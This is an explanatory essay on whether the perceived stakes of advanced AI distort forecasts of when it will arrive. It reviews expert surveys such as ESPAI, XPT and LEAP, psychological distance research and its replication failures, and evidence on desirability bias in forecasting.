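# Do Perceived Stakes Distort AI Timeline Forecasts?

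## What a timeline forecast is and what would count as distorting it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies make such forecasts, and governments and funders use them to decide how soon to prepare. People consider the stakes unusually high because machines able to do all human work might bring abundance, mass unemployment or human extinction.

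Perceived stakes are how large, and how good or bad, a forecaster believes an event's consequences would be. Sometimes they are a good reason to change a forecast, since a technology that people expect to do great good or harm attracts both money and opposition, which can speed it up or delay it. But they might also change a forecast when they have no bearing on the actual date, for example because an upheaval feels remote or because people expect what they hope for. Telling these cases apart requires being clear about what a forecast is and what it predicts.

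### A date as the summary of a distribution

Someone who answers "2045" is usually simplifying a more complicated opinion. A full forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year, and the median is the year when that probability reaches 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2045 need not expect the event in that year, and might well give it a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and another 10% chance of happening after 2100 or never.

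Three projects have collected forecasts of this kind on a large scale.

- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives its size as 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The organisers put different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups, which Grace, in *FAQ*, describes as a check on whether apparently unimportant wording changes the answers.
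- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts, by the count of Williams, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 near-term questions were known, so the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, could score the answers.
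- The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions every month to experts, superforecasters and members of the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out. Panellists date milestones and, in separate questions, judge how large AI's impact will be and whether it will be good.

Each ESPAI respondent supplies only three points on a probability curve. Half of the respondents see fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years. The other half see fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and fill in the probabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement.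 A published median therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices as well as the respondents' answers.

Some medians are also conditional on the event happening. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do agree, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If these figures are treated as one person's forecast, the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). Perceived stakes could change the 80% without changing the conditional median, in which case a comparison of conditional medians would miss the effect.

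### What the forecasts are about

Four targets come up again and again, and they are not interchangeable.

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the main target in ESPAI. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", leaving aside tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification.
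- Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the other general target in ESPAI. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that holds for every occupation.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use it for systems that can do most of the work that has economic value, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. The LEAP definition is more exacting: a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.
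- Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, and note that forecasters often make it measurable as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that these definitions tend to combine: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

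HLMI and FAOL both belong to the first stage, since the wording of each includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues misread the question when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. If it did, there would be an innocent explanation for the much later dates that respondents give for FAOL. Grace and colleagues themselves regard the two targets as quite similar.

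Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined by its consequences. Researchers can't hold the event constant while varying how much it would change the world. A forecaster who dates HLMI to 2040 and transformative AI to 2055 may simply think that society will take fifteen years to reorganise. Testing for an effect of stakes requires a target with a technical criterion that a system meets or fails regardless of what happens afterwards.

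Better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Factors other than definitions and data may therefore influence forecasts, and perceived stakes are one of several candidates.

### Magnitude and valence

Perceived stakes have two parts: magnitude, which is the size of the imagined change, and valence, which is whether the forecaster wants the change or fears it. A cure for all cancers and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity might be comparable in magnitude, but they have opposite valence.

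Fisher and Severini (2025) make a related distinction about the public debate in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the transformation will help or harm, yet the second question gets most of the attention. People who disagree bitterly about whether the change will be good or bad may agree that it will be enormous.

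LEAP measures magnitude and valence separately. For magnitude it uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how broadly they affect society, whether for good or ill. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the spring 2026 wave, the average expert gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The public expected a smaller impact than experts did (a mean level of 7.25, against 8.06). On valence, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be somewhat or very positive, against 42.0% of the public. Because the two groups differ on both magnitude and valence, one cannot tell from comparing their dates which of the two, if either, is responsible for a difference.

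Valence is rarely purely positive or negative. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many of the forecasters studied presumably both hope for the event and fear it.

### The stakes effect and distortion

Suppose a laboratory publishes a list of 1,000 work tasks and defines the event to be forecast as a single AI system completing all of them, under supervision and within a fixed budget. Two forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, receive the list, the definition and the same evidence on past scores, chip prices and research spending. Tomas's copy of the evidence has an extra sentence saying that a system able to complete the tasks would end paid work. Ruth's median date for the event is 2040, and Tomas's is 2049.

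If nothing but the extra sentence separates them, those nine years are a stakes effect: the difference in forecast date for one and the same event when only its perceived stakes differ. In symbols, let m(s) be the median date that a forecaster gives under perceived stakes s, with the event and the other evidence held fixed. Then

stakes effect = m(high stakes) − m(low stakes)

and a positive number means a later date. Distortion is the part of a stakes effect that the evidence does not justify. If j is the shift that the evidence does justify, then

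distortion = stakes effect − j.

Suppose the file contains good evidence that governments would delay a machine that ended paid work, and four years is a fair estimate of the delay. Then j is 4, and five of the nine years are distortion. If all nine years were warranted, there would be no distortion. Subtracting j also shows the opposite mistake. If Tomas had kept his date at 2040 despite good evidence for a four-year delay, the stakes effect would be zero, but his date would be four years too early.

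In practice, j is the hard part. A question's wording can shrink it, as ESPAI's does in two ways. Respondents judge whether machines could do the work, which sets aside most concerns about whether people would allow them to. For HLMI, respondents also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Neither instruction removes the effect of stakes on investment, since greater expected benefits can attract more money and make the machines feasible sooner.

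The stakes can also have a subtler effect, by changing how a forecaster interprets the criterion. Tomas might reason that if passing the test would end paid work, the 1,000 tasks must be harder than they look. He would then be forecasting a harder event than Ruth, and a later date would be reasonable. An experimenter can reduce this problem by making the criterion very explicit, or by checking afterwards how hard each forecaster thought the tasks were.

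Ruth and Tomas are different people, so Tomas might have said 2049 even without the extra sentence. A real test would need to randomly assign many forecasters to read one version or the other, so that temperament and background even out between the groups.

Much of what goes wrong in forecasting is not distortion in this sense. If Ruth and Tomas both overestimate how fast chips will get cheaper, and both give dates six years too early, that is ordinary error. It affects both versions equally, so it cancels in the subtraction. Noise is the variation that would appear if Tomas answered on Monday and again on Friday. With enough respondents it tends to average out, whereas a stakes effect would not. Some biases also persist after averaging but have nothing to do with stakes. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed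 years put it 34 years away. Both groups were asked about the same machine with the same consequences, so the gap came from the question format alone.

Disagreement about evidence is harder to set aside, because people who disagree about dates often disagree about stakes too. Grace notes that ESPAI respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did and also gave higher median probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment. The groups may differ in training, in employers or in what they read, any of which could shift both answers, so this pattern doesn't show that fear pulls dates forward. Early dates could also increase fear, since someone who expects HLMI in 2030 may fear it more because there is so little time to prepare.

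The XPT poses the same difficulty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments changed neither group's views much. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views. That would be a failure of judgement, but people can cling to an opinion for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Correlations like this are probably best treated as suggestions for experiments.

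### How far a small shading moves the date

A stakes effect of nine years sounds like a gross failure of judgement. It can come from a very slight one. Suppose that the event has the same chance h of arriving in any given year, provided that it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, or (1 − h)^t. The median is the t at which this falls to one half:

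t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

If h, the yearly probability of arrival, is 5%, the median is about 13.5 years away. If h is 3%, it is about 22.8 years away. That two-point difference moves the median by nine years, and hardly anyone could tell by introspection whether their own yearly probability was nearer 3% or 5%. The gap looks more modest in the probability of arrival within ten years, which is 40% when h is 5% and 26% when h is 3%.

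The size of the jump depends on the starting point. Lowering the yearly chance from 10% to 8% delays the median by less than two years, from 6.6 to 8.3 years. Lowering it from 3% to 1% delays the median by 46 years, from 22.8 to 69. The same two-point reduction would therefore look small in people who expect the event soon and large in people who expect it late. Comparisons of stakes effects across events need to include the probabilities as well as the dates, because otherwise forecasts of the more distant event will seem more biased merely because it is further away.

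A constant yearly chance is a simplification, and it probably exaggerates how sensitive the median is for forecasters who think progress is building towards a threshold. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each year, the median is about 11 years away. Cutting each year's chance by two-fifths, the same proportion as a cut from 5% to 3%, moves the median to between 14 and 15 years away. This is a delay of about three and a half years, compared with nine under a constant chance.

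### Which way each effect would push

Perceived stakes might move a forecast date without justification in four main ways, and not all of them move it in the same direction.

| Candidate effect | Why the date would move | Event the forecaster wants | Event the forecaster fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A radical change feels remote | Later | Later |
| Hope | A wanted outcome seems more likely | Earlier | Later |
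| Fear | A worse outcome seems more likely | No prediction | Earlier |
| Cost of error | One kind of mistake costs more than the other | Either way | Either way |

Distance is short for psychological distance, meaning how far an event feels from oneself in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Its effect depends on how large the stakes are, so it should delay the forecast dates of a utopia and a catastrophe alike. Hope is what psychologists call desirability bias, or wishful thinking, and its effect depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. Fear stands for a severity effect, in which people judge an outcome more likely because it would be worse. Hope and fear therefore have opposite effects on forecasts of a feared event. A forecaster who dreads mass unemployment might predict a later date because she does not want it to happen, or an earlier one because it would be so bad.

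The penalty for error is the least predictable of the four. It arises under asymmetric loss, where erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other. An official who would have no defences ready if AI came early has a reason to name an early date, while a scientist who would look foolish if AI hadn't arrived by the predicted year has a reason to name a late one. Either might privately believe something else, in which case the stakes have changed the stated forecast but not the belief.

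Some of these effects can cancel, so a test that uses only a feared event could find no stakes effect even when hope and fear are both strong. Varying magnitude and valence separately makes for a better test. Suppose that, compared with a neutral description of the same technical criterion, describing a large change delays the forecast date by five years when forecasters want the change and by thirteen when they fear it. The average delay of nine years is what distance would produce. The eight-year gap between the two versions suggests that hope has a stronger effect than any opposing effect of fear. What forecasters stand to lose by being wrong could also produce either pattern, unless the experimenter controls that too.

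## Psychological distance: do radical events seem further away?

The main reason to suspect that people place radical events too far in the future, whether they want or fear them, comes from construal level theory, a theory in social psychology about how people think about things that are not here and now. Construal level is how abstractly (high) or concretely (low) someone represents an event. Thinking of moving house as boxes and a van is a low-level construal, while thinking of it as starting a new life is a high-level one.

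In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out the theory for distance in time and suggested that it also applies to distance in space, social distance and likelihood. The theory, with later additions, has two main claims.

- **Distance raises abstraction.** People usually know few details about a distant event and can put off decisions about it, so they get into the habit of thinking only about its purpose and main features. Trope and Liberman argue that people keep this habit even when they have all the details.
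- **Abstraction raises felt distance.** Because people associate the two, thinking about an event abstractly should make it seem later, further away or less likely.

The argument about AI dates depends on the second claim, which psychologists still rely on. For example, *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* (2026) describes the link between distance and abstraction as running in both directions.

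The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory into discussions of the future on his blog, Overcoming Bias, from 2008 onwards. He distinguishes near from far thinking. In near mode, people deal with practical details, such as what a thing costs and what might go wrong with it. In far mode, they think in broad categories, follow simple theories with a lot of confidence, and pay more attention to ideals. Hanson adds a social explanation: near thinking guides what people do, while far thinking mostly affects how they look to others. People face few consequences for being wrong about the year 2060, so little stops them from expressing an attitude rather than an estimate.

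Hanson's account is a reason to distrust casual opinions about advanced AI, but it doesn't clearly predict late forecasts. Far thinking makes things seem remote, but it also makes people confident in simple stories, some of which have AI arriving very soon. The part about distance and abstraction relies on the same experiments as construal level theory, but the social part could be true even if those experiments were worthless.

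### The argument for later dates

The argument that psychological distance delays AI forecasts has four premises:

1. People represent radical events more abstractly than modest ones.
2. Representing an event abstractly makes it feel remote or unlikely.
3. That feeling changes the dates or probabilities that people state.
4. All this holds for experts who give numerical forecasts, as well as for laypeople.

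The conclusion follows only if all four are true, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality. The experiments below are about door locks, poker hands and causes of death rather than AI, so applying any of them to AI forecasts is an extrapolation.

### Do people represent radical events more abstractly?

There is little direct evidence, because experimenters in this field have mostly varied how distant an event is, not how radical it is. Trope and Liberman come closest, suggesting that a reward of $10,000 brings people's central goals to mind more than a reward of $10 does. If so, people would think more abstractly when the magnitude is greater. But Trope and Liberman had not tested this idea. They offer it as a possible reason why delay reduces the value of large sums less steeply than that of small ones.

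There is also an indirect route. Radical events often seem unlikely, and *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) argued that people represent unlikely events more abstractly. In one experiment, participants imagined situations such as a camping trip and sorted the objects involved into fewer, broader groups when the situation was unlikely to occur. This route depends on the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, which is the most thoroughly tested part of the theory and has not held up well.

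Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, each on a different kind of distance, and imagined either close or distant versions of everyday activities. They then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each activity. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) and "securing the house" (abstract). The measure of abstraction was the number of abstract descriptions a participant chose.

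The table below gives the results as values of d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means that distance raised abstraction, as the theory predicts. The experiments on time and space repeated well-known studies from 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same designs.

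| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original d | New d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside the participant's city | A new home near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person similar to the participant | A dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) |
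| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving house | A 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

If scores follow a bell curve, about 82% of the distant group score above the close group's average when d is 0.92, and about 53% do when d is 0.08. With no effect, 50% would. At a d of 0.08, participants who imagined next year chose, on average, about a third of one extra abstract description out of 19.

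The social effect was significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this seems to be because the measure confounded abstraction with valence. Other people rated the abstract descriptions as more positive than the concrete ones (d = 0.75). Participants apparently chose flattering descriptions for people like themselves, and many of those were abstract. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for valence, the social effect fell to 0.006, the time effect rose slightly to 0.12, and the other two stayed close to zero.

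It seems unlikely that the experiments were too weak to detect an effect. Participants rated the distant versions as much more distant than the close ones (d between 0.98 and 1.98), and each experiment had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Scores on the measure also change strongly (d = 1.42) when experimenters directly tell people to think abstractly or concretely. However, the measure covers only whether people describe an action by its purpose or by its method, so the experiments could have missed an effect on other aspects of abstraction.

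The original studies, by contrast, had only 32 participants for time and 68 for space. Detecting a time effect of the newly estimated size with 80% power would take almost 5,000 participants. Studies this small can reach statistical significance only if the estimated effect is large, so a literature made up of them will tend to exaggerate effects. Calderon and colleagues also cite an unpublished reanalysis of earlier experiments on distance and abstraction, in which Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect near zero after correcting for publication bias.

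A separate preregistered experiment, reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, gave the theory more support. In it, 485 Californian students spent a minute imagining their life either one day or one year ahead, then completed the same kind of questionnaire. The one-year group chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, against 12.60 in the one-day group (d = 0.276, confidence interval 0.097 to 0.455). The full minute of imagining may have made the distance more vivid than it was in the larger project. However, the paper also lists an unpublished study of 897 people, by Bar-Anan, in which distance slightly lowered abstraction. Distance in time probably has a real but small effect, roughly a tenth to a third of the original estimate.

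People may still represent radical events abstractly, but we can no longer infer this from the claim that such events feel distant or unlikely. A simpler reason to believe it is that nobody has seen a machine that can do all human work, so people have few details to imagine. This sort of abstraction is just a lack of information, which could be a fair reason to forecast a later date. If nobody can describe the remaining steps to a technology, there may well be many of them. A stakes effect that arose this way would be at least partly justified.

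How abstract an event seems also depends on the question. In the earlier example, Ruth and Tomas both received a list of 1,000 specific tasks, and only the extra sentence about the end of paid work was abstract. Because the list is so concrete, that sentence might make little difference to how they represent the event.

### Does abstract thinking make an event seem less likely?

The large replication doesn't test this premise. Calderon and colleagues changed the distance and measured abstraction, whereas the argument about AI depends on abstraction changing felt distance. Either effect could exist without the other.

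The best-known evidence is from Wakslak and Trope (2009), *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*. They put participants in an abstract frame of mind by having them name the category a thing belongs to, or in a concrete one by having them name an example of it. Participants then read about people such as Scott, who is deciding whether to take a cooking class, and estimated the probability that he would. Those in the abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities. The same happened with a visual task, in which participants looked at large letters made up of small ones and searched for either the large letters (abstract) or the small ones (concrete). None of these exercises gave participants any information about cooking classes that would justify a different estimate, so the whole difference was distortion in the sense used here.

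Earlier experiments by Liberman, Trope, McCrea and Sherman (2007), described in Kanten's doctoral thesis *Looking at the World from a Distance*, measured when people expected an action to happen. Participants first thought about either why or how somebody would do something, such as open a bank account. Those who had thought about why expected the person to do it later. The researchers also found that people predicted later dates for actions described abstractly ("call a high school friend") than for actions described concretely ("dial the number of a high school friend"). This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the proposed effect on AI timelines. But predicting when somebody will open an account is mostly a judgement about their motivation, and thinking about how they would do it may simply make it seem as if they have already started.

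The comparison between calling and dialling also shows why the effect would be strange reasoning. Dialling is only one of several ways to try to call a friend, and a broad event should come no later than any particular version of it. Similarly, "machines do most office work" could happen in many more ways than "a language model replaces the accounts department at every large firm", so if anything it should get an earlier date.

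Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, extended the work on probability to serious events. They divided 93 students and alumni of a German university into three groups. For 30 items such as flower, one group named a broader category (plant) to prompt abstract thinking, another named an example (rose) to prompt concrete thinking, and a control group did neither. Participants then estimated how likely a person in Germany was to die within a year from various causes, including flu, cancer and traffic accidents. The abstract group gave lower risk estimates than the concrete group. On most measures the concrete group's estimates were also higher than the control group's, so concrete thinking raised the estimates, which explains at least part of the gap. The differences were weaker when 115 other participants estimated their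 own risk of death.

In *Probability as a psychological distance*, Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) argued that low probability leads people to think about an outcome more abstractly, and so to give more weight to how good it would be than to how they would achieve it. If they are right, a forecaster who already considers transformative AI unlikely would think more about its benefits than its obstacles. This is relevant to the theory but less so to this premise, because it doesn't show that thinking about the benefits makes transformative AI seem unlikely.

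Several experiments therefore support the claim that abstraction lowers the probabilities people give, but the support is provisional. Naming categories is a priming task, meaning it is supposed to influence a later, unrelated judgement, and psychologists have had a lot of trouble reproducing priming effects. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the construal level literature than its sample sizes could plausibly produce. And researchers expected abstraction to create a feeling of distance because they believed that distance reliably creates abstraction. Now that the effect of distance on abstraction looks so small, there is much less theoretical reason to expect the reverse effect.

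### From a feeling of distance to a date

Suppose that radical AI does feel remote. Does this change the number that a forecaster writes down?

In *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, Wakslak (2012) tested whether people place unlikely events in distant times and places. In one of her five experiments, students read about a friend who plays ten rounds of poker and gets one very common hand and one very rare hand. On average, they guessed that the common hand came in round 3.5 and the rare one in round 5.2, though neither hand was more likely in one round than another. In another, participants divided $100 between the favourite and the underdog in a boxing match. They put $17.26 on the underdog when the match was 3,000 miles away and $10.08 when it was 3 miles away.

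In a third experiment, participants judged how likely a man named Sam, who would be renting a house either a day or a year from then, was to have a mishap that renters' insurance would cover. The pattern of results matters for forecasts with fixed dates.

| What participants read about claims | Sam rents in a day | Sam rents in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A large percentage of customers collect money | 58.75% | 41.92% |
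| A very small percentage collect money | 15.29% | 28.67% |

Distance made the common event seem less likely and the rare event more likely. If forecasters treat radical AI as a rare event, they would shift some of their probability from near years to later ones. They would then give a later median date without necessarily thinking that radical AI is less likely to arrive eventually.

In the last experiment, a player drew a card, and an ace would win him $2, lose him $2 or make no difference. Participants expected the ace more when the casino was on the other side of the country, and whether the ace won him money, lost him money or did neither had no detectable effect. That agrees with the prediction that distance should delay hoped-for and feared events alike. But $2 is a very small stake, and 72 participants split over six versions were too few to detect a modest difference.

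These studies are also small, with between 28 and 72 participants each, and some of their results only just reach statistical significance. Expecting an unlikely hand later is a mistake in the poker game, but the same inference is correct for a technology that can arrive only once, because a lower chance in each year means a later median date. Any distortion in AI forecasts would therefore have to come in earlier, when the forecaster decides how unlikely AI is.

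Kanten's own experiments measured how long people expect work to take. Participants who imagined doing a task a year ahead gave estimates up to 60% longer than those who imagined doing it soon, and differences in motivation or available time did not explain this. Estimates were also longer when the task was hypothetical and when an unrelated exercise had put participants in an abstract frame of mind. Kanten's explanation is that an hour seems shorter to someone thinking in terms of years, so the same work seems to need more hours. Participants in an abstract frame of mind also drew a shorter line to represent an hour, which supports this explanation.

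There isn't much reason to think the largest of these effects would carry over in full to AI timelines. Participants estimated the working time for tasks they would do themselves, such as typing out an old diary, not the date when something would happen. Kanten stresses that predicting working time is different from predicting a date, and that people make different errors in each. If the effect did carry over in full, someone who would otherwise expect 15 more years of AI research might expect 24.

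How far away an event feels can also differ from the date people give for it. An abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner* describes experiments in which people thinking abstractly gave later estimates in absolute units but sooner ones in relative units. The proposed reason is that they compare the estimate with a longer stretch of time. A historian of technology who expects AI in thirty years might feel that it is closer than an investor who expects it in eight. Asking people whether AI feels close is therefore a poor substitute for asking what year they expect it.

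### Do experts react in the same way?

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the average age in the large replication was under 22. The main exception is the third experiment by Lermer and colleagues, in which 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company answered the questionnaire on causes of death.

The abstract and concrete groups of managers did not differ in their risk estimates. Both tended to give higher estimates than the control group, so abstract thinking didn't make the risks seem more remote. The control group's estimates were mostly accurate for very rare causes of death but too low for common ones.

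Lermer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that risk managers know roughly what the true figures are, so they have less need to rely on feeling. This wouldn't apply to AI researchers, who have no past cases of machines taking over all human work to draw figures from. The second is that the exercise didn't work. Many of the managers were puzzled at being asked to name categories in a survey about risk, which may have made all of them think harder and more concretely. If so, the experiment shows very little about whether experts are immune to the effect.

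An effect from naming 30 categories would presumably wear off long before the end of a serious forecasting exercise like the XPT, where participants argued for four months. But an event that is hard to imagine in detail would stay that way unless the discussion led people to fill in the details.

### Why abstract thinking might bring dates closer

Construal level theory can also support the opposite conclusion. Questions about how good an outcome would be are abstract, while questions about how to bring it about are concrete. Someone who thinks abstractly about AI might therefore focus on what it would do for the world, overlook the data shortages, failed experiments and power cuts that could delay it, and forecast too early a date.

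Trope and Liberman report several results that fit this.

- Students planned how many hours to spend on various activities in a coming week. They planned 67.5 hours in total for the next week, but 81.5 hours for a week a year away. For the near week, those who planned more study planned less leisure. For the distant week there was no such trade-off, as if the two didn't compete for the same hours.
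- Students who had to choose an assignment for the near future preferred an easy one on a dull topic. For an assignment nine weeks later they were more willing to take a hard one on an interesting topic, even though they would have one week to finish it in both cases.
- People made more confident predictions about how somebody would behave in a year than about how the same person would behave the next day, because they took less account of circumstances.

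Trope and Liberman connect this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take because one imagines the work going smoothly. *Reversals of task duration estimates* argues that thinking about how to do a task shortens time estimates for simple tasks but lengthens them for complex ones, so thinking about why to do it would have the opposite effect in each case. Building a machine that can do all human work is extremely complex, so by this reasoning, thinking about it abstractly should make it seem quicker.

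This evidence also has gaps when applied to AI forecasts. As Trope and Liberman point out, a student who picks a hard assignment for later may know how hard it is but care less about the difficulty. An AI forecaster is asked directly about feasibility and can't set it aside as easily. The planning fallacy also concerns people's own plans, while most AI forecasters are predicting other people's work.

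Kanten accepts that the theory can predict either direction, and suggests that distance may have opposing effects at the same time. He found that hypothetical tasks seem longer, but in one experiment he reviews, people expected to finish part of a scavenger hunt faster when it was hypothetical.

Which effect is stronger might depend on which trend a forecaster has in mind. Kanten describes a study by Henderson and colleagues (2006) in which participants saw graphs of a trend that lasted several years and reversed in the final year. Participants thought the trend more likely to resume when the graphs were about a university abroad rather than their own. If abstract thinking about AI also makes people rely more on trends, a forecaster thinking of the rapid rise in AI test scores will give an earlier date, while one thinking of two centuries of fairly steady economic growth will see transformative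 AI as a departure from the trend and give a later one.

An experiment could test the two predictions by asking a random half of forecasters to write out the steps remaining before a fixed technical criterion is met, and then asking everyone when they expect it to be met. The forecasts of those who wrote out the steps should be earlier than the other half's if abstraction mainly makes AI feel remote, and later if it mainly makes people overlook obstacles. Writing out the steps might also remind people of relevant evidence, so both groups would need to read the same list of steps beforehand.

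## Desirability: do forecasters predict what they hope for?

Unlike psychological distance, desirability bias (expecting what one wants) should lead hopeful forecasters to give earlier dates than fearful ones for the same technical achievement, even when both groups have the same evidence.

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) uses the term "desirability bias" only for cases where wanting an outcome causes people to expect it. This definition excludes several things that look similar, so a survey in which enthusiasts gave earlier dates for AI would not be enough to show the bias.

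- **General optimism.** A roulette player may be too confident of winning because he thinks that red is due after a run of black. He would expect red just as firmly if it lost him money. Likewise, somebody who extrapolates carelessly from AI test scores may give too early a date without wanting AI at all.
- **Better information.** In 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the American presidency, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But what voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both their preference and their prediction, and some people back whoever they expect to win. An AI researcher who sees impressive unpublished results might similarly become both keener on the technology and surer that it is close.
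- **Control.** A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so her wish is a good reason to expect a win. The head of a large AI company is partly in the same position.
- **Hopeful talk.** The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants in early experiments might be stating their wishes without believing them. A founder looking for investors has an obvious reason to do this.

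Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing which outcome participants should want. Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of such experiments with outcomes the participants couldn't control.

### Guessing an outcome and stating its probability

Most of the experiments used cards. In the original version, Marks (1951) had children draw from packs with a known proportion of picture cards. A picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect was smaller in adults. When Irwin (1953) repeated the experiment with undergraduates, 61% expected a marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

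Krizan and Windschitl pooled the results separately for different kinds of answer.

| What participants gave | Setting | Pooled effect of desirability (95% confidence interval) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess at the outcome | Games of chance | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) | 841 |
| A probability or confidence rating | Games of chance | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | 286 |
| A probability | Contests and other realistic events | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) | 409 |

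An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if half of the participants predict a card when it would cost them money, about 69% predict it when it would win them money. That odds ratio is equivalent to a g of about 0.45, where g is d corrected for small samples. In games of chance, then, people often guess that they will get what they want, but they don't give it a higher probability.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest a few reasons for the gap. Someone who knows that half of the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability, so hope has little influence on her answer. If she has to guess the outcome, she needs some way to break the tie, and may choose the outcome that wins her the prize. People may also need a lower probability to predict a good outcome than a bad one, in which case hope changes their prediction but not their underlying belief. For example, they might predict a wanted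 card at a probability of 45% but an unwanted one only at 55%.

Published AI forecasts include both probabilities and guesses at an outcome. A survey respondent who gives the chance of AI within 10, 20 and 50 years is stating probabilities, while a chief executive who tells a journalist "2030" is closer to guessing an outcome. By this evidence, hope should influence the chief executive's answer more. But the card games may understate how much hope affects probability estimates in AI forecasting, because players were told how many cards were marked and AI forecasters have no comparable figure.

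The third row of the table is more relevant to AI for this reason, but it is also the least reliable. It combines five experiments with results ranging from a large bias (g = 1.30) to a slight one in the opposite direction (−0.21). Two other experiments, which found no significant effect, were left out because their published reports lacked the necessary figures.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran seven experiments on probability estimates and found almost no wishful thinking. In the first four, participants looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. They did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the four, their estimates tended to be lower when it would win them money. Participants were judging the proportions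 by eye, so the lack of bias is harder to explain as the result of repeating a known proportion.

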